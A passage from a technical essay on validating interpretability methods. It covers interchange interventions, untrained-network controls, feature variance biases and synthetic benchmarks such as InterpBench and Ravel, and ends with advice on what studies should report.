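With a sufficiently flexible map, almost any network can provably appear to implement almost any algorithm that produces the same answers. Suppose each input produces a different hidden vector. An invertible map can give each vector new coordinates, one for the value of the supposed variable and the rest to identify the input. Swapping the first coordinate then creates a combination that no natural input has. The map can send this combination back to whichever hidden vector produces the desired output, so the swap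 succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the Mary and John example. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the order of the two names. On new sentences, the swaps worked almost perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

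In another experiment, a small network had to compare two equalities: whether its first two inputs were equal, and whether its last two were. Linear swaps of these equalities worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while nonlinear swaps worked in every layer. This is weak evidence that the third layer stores the equalities in a nonlinear form, because the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% even when the network had random weights.

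A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on linear synthetic data is weak evidence that a method will work on a network with nonlinear features. A high score from a more flexible method is not enough on its own either. Researchers should at least run the same method on an untrained network. If it also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

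### Variance, noise and the number of concepts

Generators often give equally important features similar strengths, but trained networks may not. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two independent features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. Although the network computed both perfectly on new examples, the linear feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the nonlinear one explained only about 5%.

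If both features have two equally common values, a tenfold difference in variance makes the gap between the class averages about three times as large for the easy feature. By the formula given earlier, estimating the hard feature's direction equally well would take ten times as many examples. Leaving out the hard feature also adds only a tenth as much to an SAE's reconstruction error as leaving out the easy one. In *SynthSAEBench*, by contrast, the mean strength of features ranges only from 5 to 4, so a single firing of the strongest feature adds only about 1.6 times as much to a vector's squared length as a firing of the weakest.

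Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports similar biases in transformers and image networks. It also reports that the biases affect which feature a model uses when it learns a new classification task. Variance can therefore influence later learning even though it is a poor measure of a feature's importance to the current task.

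The benchmarks use Gaussian noise largely for convenience, but the "noise" in a real network includes other concepts, some of which may switch on and off. LEACE blocks linear prediction whatever the distribution, but its protection against nonlinear probes on the JSE data depended on the features being Gaussian.

Separate noise dimensions are also unrealistic. In the network Lampinen and colleagues describe, even units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. On Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for food and service overlapped strongly. Findings that depend mainly on the total amount of noise, such as the error in a difference of averages, are more likely to carry over than findings about methods that examine one entry at a time.

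Unlike the maker of a generator, a researcher studying a real network doesn't know how many concepts it contains. Klein can measure a probe's response to food opinions only because someone thought to label them, and the probe may respond to other attributes that nobody has tested. To run DAS, a researcher must also decide how many dimensions a variable occupies. Sutter and colleagues found that larger subspaces gave a higher IIA, so this choice can affect whether a hypothesis appears to succeed.

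### Can a more realistic test network settle the matter?

Researchers could build one realistic network with a known mechanism and require methods to find it, instead of listing every possible difference between a generator and a real network. InterpBench is an attempt at this. Its defenders can argue that the approach turns these doubts into an engineering problem that researchers can work on step by step.

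It is hard to make a test network realistic and also know what mechanism it uses. Researchers cannot be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the mechanism they expected. They can force it to learn a chosen mechanism, but then the training or the mechanism may be unrealistic. Even then, their account of the mechanism can be incomplete, as in InterpBench networks, where some parts with no assigned role still affect the output.

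Networks with planted mechanisms can be useful for testing methods, but a high score on them is limited evidence that a method will work on ordinary networks. The method might depend on something peculiar to how researchers planted the mechanisms. An exam-style test of a model's abilities doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer is a success however the model was built. A higher score on planted mechanisms is progress only if the improvement also appears under different training methods and in ordinary networks.

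### What a study should report

A study that makes a claim about real networks should first measure the relevant conditions in one. The simplest condition to measure is how often the concept and the nuisance occur together. In Klein's biographies, 85% of surgeons were men and 91% of nurses were women, so training probes on data where concept and nuisance agreed 90% of the time was close to the natural rate. For first-person words in product reviews, 90% agreement was an artificial stress test.

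The overlap between two concept directions is harder to measure, because errors in the estimated directions make it look smaller. Suppose two directions have a true cosine of 0.8, and a researcher estimates each from a separate sample. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.78 with the true direction, as in the earlier example with 50 examples per class and 16 noise dimensions, the measured overlap will be only about 0.49. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurement with larger samples until the result stops changing.

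A small sample can also make equal-variance noise look like it has a declining spectrum. If 768 dimensions have equal variances and the researcher has 768 examples, the estimated variances along the principal axes will range from almost 0 to almost 4 times the true value. With ten times as many examples, they still range from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the true value. The researcher should estimate the noise spectrum from the variation within each class, since differences between classes would otherwise count as noise.

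The synthetic test should then cover a range of values around these measurements, including combinations of them. Testing only one setting can miss an important result, as testing only uncorrelated features would have in the JSE comparison. A study should report both the average result and the settings at which the ranking of methods changes.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence an edit causes that could affect later layers, and testing the edit in different contexts. A study should also include an untrained network as a control, particularly if the method can learn a nonlinear map.

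Finally, the study needs a matched test on a real model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a useful design in *Ravel*, which tests interchange interventions on Llama2-7B. Suppose a researcher takes the part of the representation thought to encode the continent in a sentence about Tokyo and copies it into the representation of a sentence about Paris. The model's output should then place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. The benchmark averages two scores, one for whether the intended change occurs and one for whether other facts stay the same.

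The best method, a version of DAS trained on both goals, scored 60.1% on new cities, people and other entities. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5%, an SAE 48.6% and PCA 39.5%. Researchers can compare this ranking with results from a synthetic test, but the highest achievable score is unknown. A score of 60% could reflect a flaw in the method or a limit of the model's representation. For instance, a city's country determines its continent, and the model may not store the two separately. Using a synthetic version with the same associations between attributes, researchers could estimate how well a perfect edit would score if the model stored the attributes in a particular way.
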